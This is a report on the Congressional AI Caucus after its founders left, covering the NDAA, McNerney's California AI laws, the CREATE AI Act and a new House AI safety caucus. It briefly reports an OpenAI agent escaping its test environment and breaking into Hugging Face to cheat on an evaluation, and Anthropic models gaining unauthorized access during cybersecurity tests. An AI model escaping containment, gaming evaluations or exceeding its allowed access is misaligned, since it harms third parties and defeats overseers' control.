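On December 23, 2022, eleven days before Gonzalez left Congress, language very similar to the GOOD AI Act's became law in the NDAA for fiscal year 2023, a 4,408-page bill according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023* (2022). The full text is in AGORA's *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). One subsection shares much of the GOOD AI Act's wording about contracts and has the same heading as its main part, including the odd phrase "Artificial Intelligence Hygiene." As in the earlier bill, OMB has a year to act and must consult a working group from the same kinds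 of councils. But contracts need only include "considerations" for securing AI systems, where H.R. 7296 had "requirements," and the provision expires after five years instead of ten. The law also exempts the intelligence agencies.

The two texts overlap too closely for coincidence and almost certainly share a source. That source is more likely the Senate than Gonzalez, because Peters and Portman introduced their bill five months before he and Lawrence introduced theirs. Nothing in the public record shows that the House version affected the final text.

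## What happened to the caucus after both co-chairs left?

When Gonzalez and McNerney left Congress on January 3, 2023, the vice chairs they had appointed took over the AI Caucus. The new leaders did more to promote legislation, but other House groups took on much of the new work on AI. In November 2026, one of the caucus's chairs helped start a second caucus on AI safety.

### Why Gonzalez and McNerney left

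On January 13, 2021, ten days into his second term, Gonzalez was one of ten House Republicans who voted to impeach President Trump over the attack on the Capitol. The Ohio Republican Party's central committee censured him, and Trump endorsed a former White House aide, Max Miller, to challenge him in the primary. Gonzalez and his family also received continual threats and needed extra security. He announced on September 16, 2021, that he would not run again. Ohio was also losing a House seat because its population had grown slowly, and his district no longer exists.

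McNerney announced his retirement in January 2022, shortly after California redrew its congressional districts, so both co-chairs already knew they were leaving when they named Anna Eshoo and Michael McCaul as vice chairs that March. The appointments look like succession planning, though the announcement did not present them that way. The departures may help explain why the outputs promised from AI Across America are missing, since both men who promised them left within ten months.

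Gonzalez does not seem to have done any public work on AI since.

### McNerney's AI laws in California

McNerney won a seat in the California Senate in 2024 and joined its committee on privacy, digital technologies and consumer protection, which handles AI bills. At the 2018 forum, he had said that AI would replace parts of jobs and create new opportunities, but he now sounded more worried. In *Lawmakers gear up for more debate on AI in the new session*, a news excerpt on his website, he named the effect on people's jobs as one of his biggest concerns and said he wanted to make sure that AI "doesn't act on its own in a way that would be destructive." Gonzalez did not raise the second concern in any of his known statements on AI.

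McNerney's first major AI bill in Sacramento, the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 7), would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), it would also have banned companies from using these systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion. Both chambers passed the bill in September 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13. HR Dive reported that Newsom shared McNerney's concern but objected that the bill put "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even "the most innocuous tools."

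McNerney tried again with SB 947, which covers only firing and discipline, while SB 7 also covered hiring and promotion. The new bill requires an employer that uses AI to help make such a decision to have a person oversee and verify it, and to tell the worker. The Assembly approved it 53-14 and the Senate 28-10, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, along with other AI bills described in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Enforcement is the law's weak point because workers cannot sue under it and depend on the labor commissioner, the attorney general or local prosecutors to catch a manager who approves whatever the software recommends.

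His other main bill, SB 813, deals with the safety of AI systems themselves. Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. It creates a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI models, while a companion law from the Assembly sets up a state registry of AI auditors and independence standards for them, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). McNerney called the framework the first of its kind in the nation, though Illinois had enacted a law in July requiring annual independent audits of major frontier AI developers. McNerney said in his *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so.

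SB 947 puts direct limits on private businesses, which McNerney's main AI bill in Congress did not do. Part of the reason is probably that Democrats have large majorities in both chambers of the California legislature, so he no longer needs a Republican partner.

### New leaders for the caucus

In the House, Eshoo and McCaul moved up to co-chair as planned. The Committee on House Administration's *118th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2023), updated on March 2, lists both under "Chair/Co-Chair(s)." The AI Caucus was therefore on the official register within two months of the start of the new Congress, after being absent from the surviving lists for the previous one. It still had very little staff time, and the McCaul aide who was a contact for it was also a contact for the Cybersecurity Caucus.

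The register does not name any vice chairs, but Barnabi's 2023 news report, *AI Caucus introduces legislation to 'spur groundbreaking scientific research'*, describes Eshoo, McCaul, Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte as the caucus's "co-chairs and vice-chairs." Eshoo and McCaul were the co-chairs, so Beyer and Obernolte must have been the vice chairs. Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was studying machine learning at a university while serving in Congress. Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in AI and ran a video game company.

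Eshoo retired in January 2025. For the 119th Congress (2025 to 2026), the caucus's web page lists Beyer, McCaul, Obernolte and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, under the heading "Our Chairs," without separate titles. Beyer and McCaul come first, so they may be the co-chairs and the other two the vice chairs, but all four could equally be co-chairs.

### The CREATE AI Act

The caucus's four leaders introduced the CREATE AI Act together in 2023. The bill came closer to a caucus endorsement than any known bill under Gonzalez and McNerney. McCaul said he was proud to join "my AI Caucus colleagues" on it.

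The bill would establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, the shared research infrastructure that Eshoo's task force had studied. The task force published its final report in January 2023, the month that Gonzalez and McNerney left Congress. Barnabi writes that the bill would give researchers, teachers and students at universities and nonprofits computing power, curated datasets, training materials and a programming interface for working with AI models. It would also give them places to test AI systems, including through a joint project with NIST.

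Eshoo argued that only a few large technology companies had the computing power needed for AI research. This is a good reason for public funding, since university researchers are more likely to pursue questions with no commercial payoff and to publish flaws they find in companies' models. McCaul talked instead about keeping the country's lead over its adversaries.

The bill's supporters included SeedAI, the caucus's partner on the forums, and two AI companies, Microsoft and Anthropic. They deserve credit for backing a program meant to reduce the advantage of large companies, but Microsoft also rents out computing power, so it had a business interest in the program.

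The 2023 bill did not become law before the 118th Congress ended. Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced it in March 2025 as H.R. 2385. In *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), the Computing Research Association warned that the bill faced new challenges in Washington, particularly from the Trump administration. The bill mattered more by then because, as FedScoop reported, the National Science Foundation's pilot needed legislation to continue. The pilot had followed an executive order by President Biden, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

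Even so, the House Science Committee approved an amended version 29-0 on June 25, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) lists 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors. Gonzalez had been the only Republican House sponsor of the task force bill in 2020, so Republican support for the idea had grown. The full House had not voted on the current bill by the start of September, and it will expire if not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

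### Work outside the caucus

On February 20, 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a task force, separate from the caucus, to decide what Congress should do about AI. Each appointed 12 members, with Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. The members represented the main committees that deal with AI, and the task force was to write a comprehensive report with principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals, according to Speaker Mike Johnson (2024). It published the report that December.

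Three of the caucus's four leaders, Obernolte, Eshoo and Beyer, were on the task force, and McCaul was not. The caucus could have done similar work, since it also brought together members of different committees. But party leaders had asked the task force for recommendations, which made its report harder to ignore than one from a caucus that any member could join. The task force also had a specific product to deliver, unlike AI Across America. The caucus may have helped the task force by giving three of its leaders practice working on AI across party lines, though there is no direct evidence of this.

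The caucus had no shared position on the AI plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025, a major federal policy. Caucus members issued a joint statement in response, but only Democrats signed on. Bipartisan agreement was harder on a president's policy because few members want to criticize their own party's president or praise the other party's.

They found it easier to agree after an AI accident. In July 2026, without being told to, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. On September 16, Beyer and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led a letter asking House leaders to act urgently on AI legislation. Three of the ten signers were Republicans, including Obernolte. The signers called the recent incidents "warning shots" and pointed out that committees had already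 approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan had also introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Trahan, it would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to disclose the dangers, undergo outside safety reviews and report serious failures to the government. Gonzalez had wanted a voluntary framework from NIST, so this was a big change in what a Republican leader of the caucus would support.

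### A second caucus, for AI safety

Beyer, California Democrat George Whitesides and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19, 2026, as its co-chairs. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems and threats to national security as the dangers the caucus should address. The founders cited the Hugging Face breach and three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during cybersecurity tests.

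They gave the new caucus five tasks:

- develop AI safety bills and endorse existing bipartisan ones
- bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief Congress soon after a serious AI incident
- keep members and staff informed about AI and connect them with outside experts
- raise public awareness of AI safety through statements, op-eds and press events
- help shape federal AI safety policy, including by giving members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute

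Beyer described the older caucus as educational and the new one as meant to work on policy. The two differ less than this suggests. The new group's second and third tasks are close to what the AI Caucus did under Gonzalez and McNerney, and the AI Caucus's later leaders wrote the CREATE AI Act. Unlike the older caucus, the new group intends to endorse bills and campaign for them publicly. It also holds that some of AI's risks are serious enough to need new laws, a position that is not in the older caucus's mission statement. Its founders still want rapid progress, and Whitesides rejected the idea that Congress must choose between doing nothing and banning AI.

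The new caucus has 26 founding members besides its three co-chairs, so it is already larger than the AI Caucus was in September 2019. Seven of the 26 are Republicans: Obernolte, Ben Cline of Virginia, Mike Flood of Nebraska, Pat Harrigan of North Carolina, and three of Utah's four representatives (Mike Kennedy, Celeste Maloy and Blake Moore). Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called seven a notable number because the White House firmly opposes regulating AI. That is fair, although the seven and Moran together make up fewer than one in twenty House Republicans.

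The new group overlaps a lot with the older AI Caucus. Matsui and Obernolte are founding members, so three of the AI Caucus's four chairs belong to both. April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat whose husband, John Delaney, co-founded the AI Caucus, also belongs to both. McCaul is not listed as a founding member.

The rapid briefings could be the most useful part of the plan, since members of Congress would otherwise learn about an incident mostly from the news and the company involved. But the company will usually know more than anyone else, and it has an interest in making the incident sound minor. The founders also plan to invite independent experts and officials, which will help only if they can see the evidence themselves. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, is more pessimistic. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New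 Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he argued that technology executives fund politicians and write the laws meant to regulate them, and that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it."

### Who might replace McCaul?

McCaul will leave Congress in January 2027. He announced on September 14, 2025, that he would serve out his current term but not run for a twelfth, and would then look for a new challenge in national security and foreign policy, according to CBS News' *Texas Republican Rep. Michael McCaul announces he will not seek reelection*. Roll Call (2025) described him as one of the few prominent senior House Republicans left from the party's internationalist wing. He is also the last of the four people who led the AI Caucus in 2022.

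Obernolte is the obvious successor because he is the only other Republican among the chairs, but there seems to be no announcement yet. Many of the same people are in both caucuses, so members may decide that one is enough. Newsweek reported that Democrats will control the House from January. The new caucus should therefore find it easier to get hearings for safety bills, but it will still need Republican support for any that President Trump opposes.
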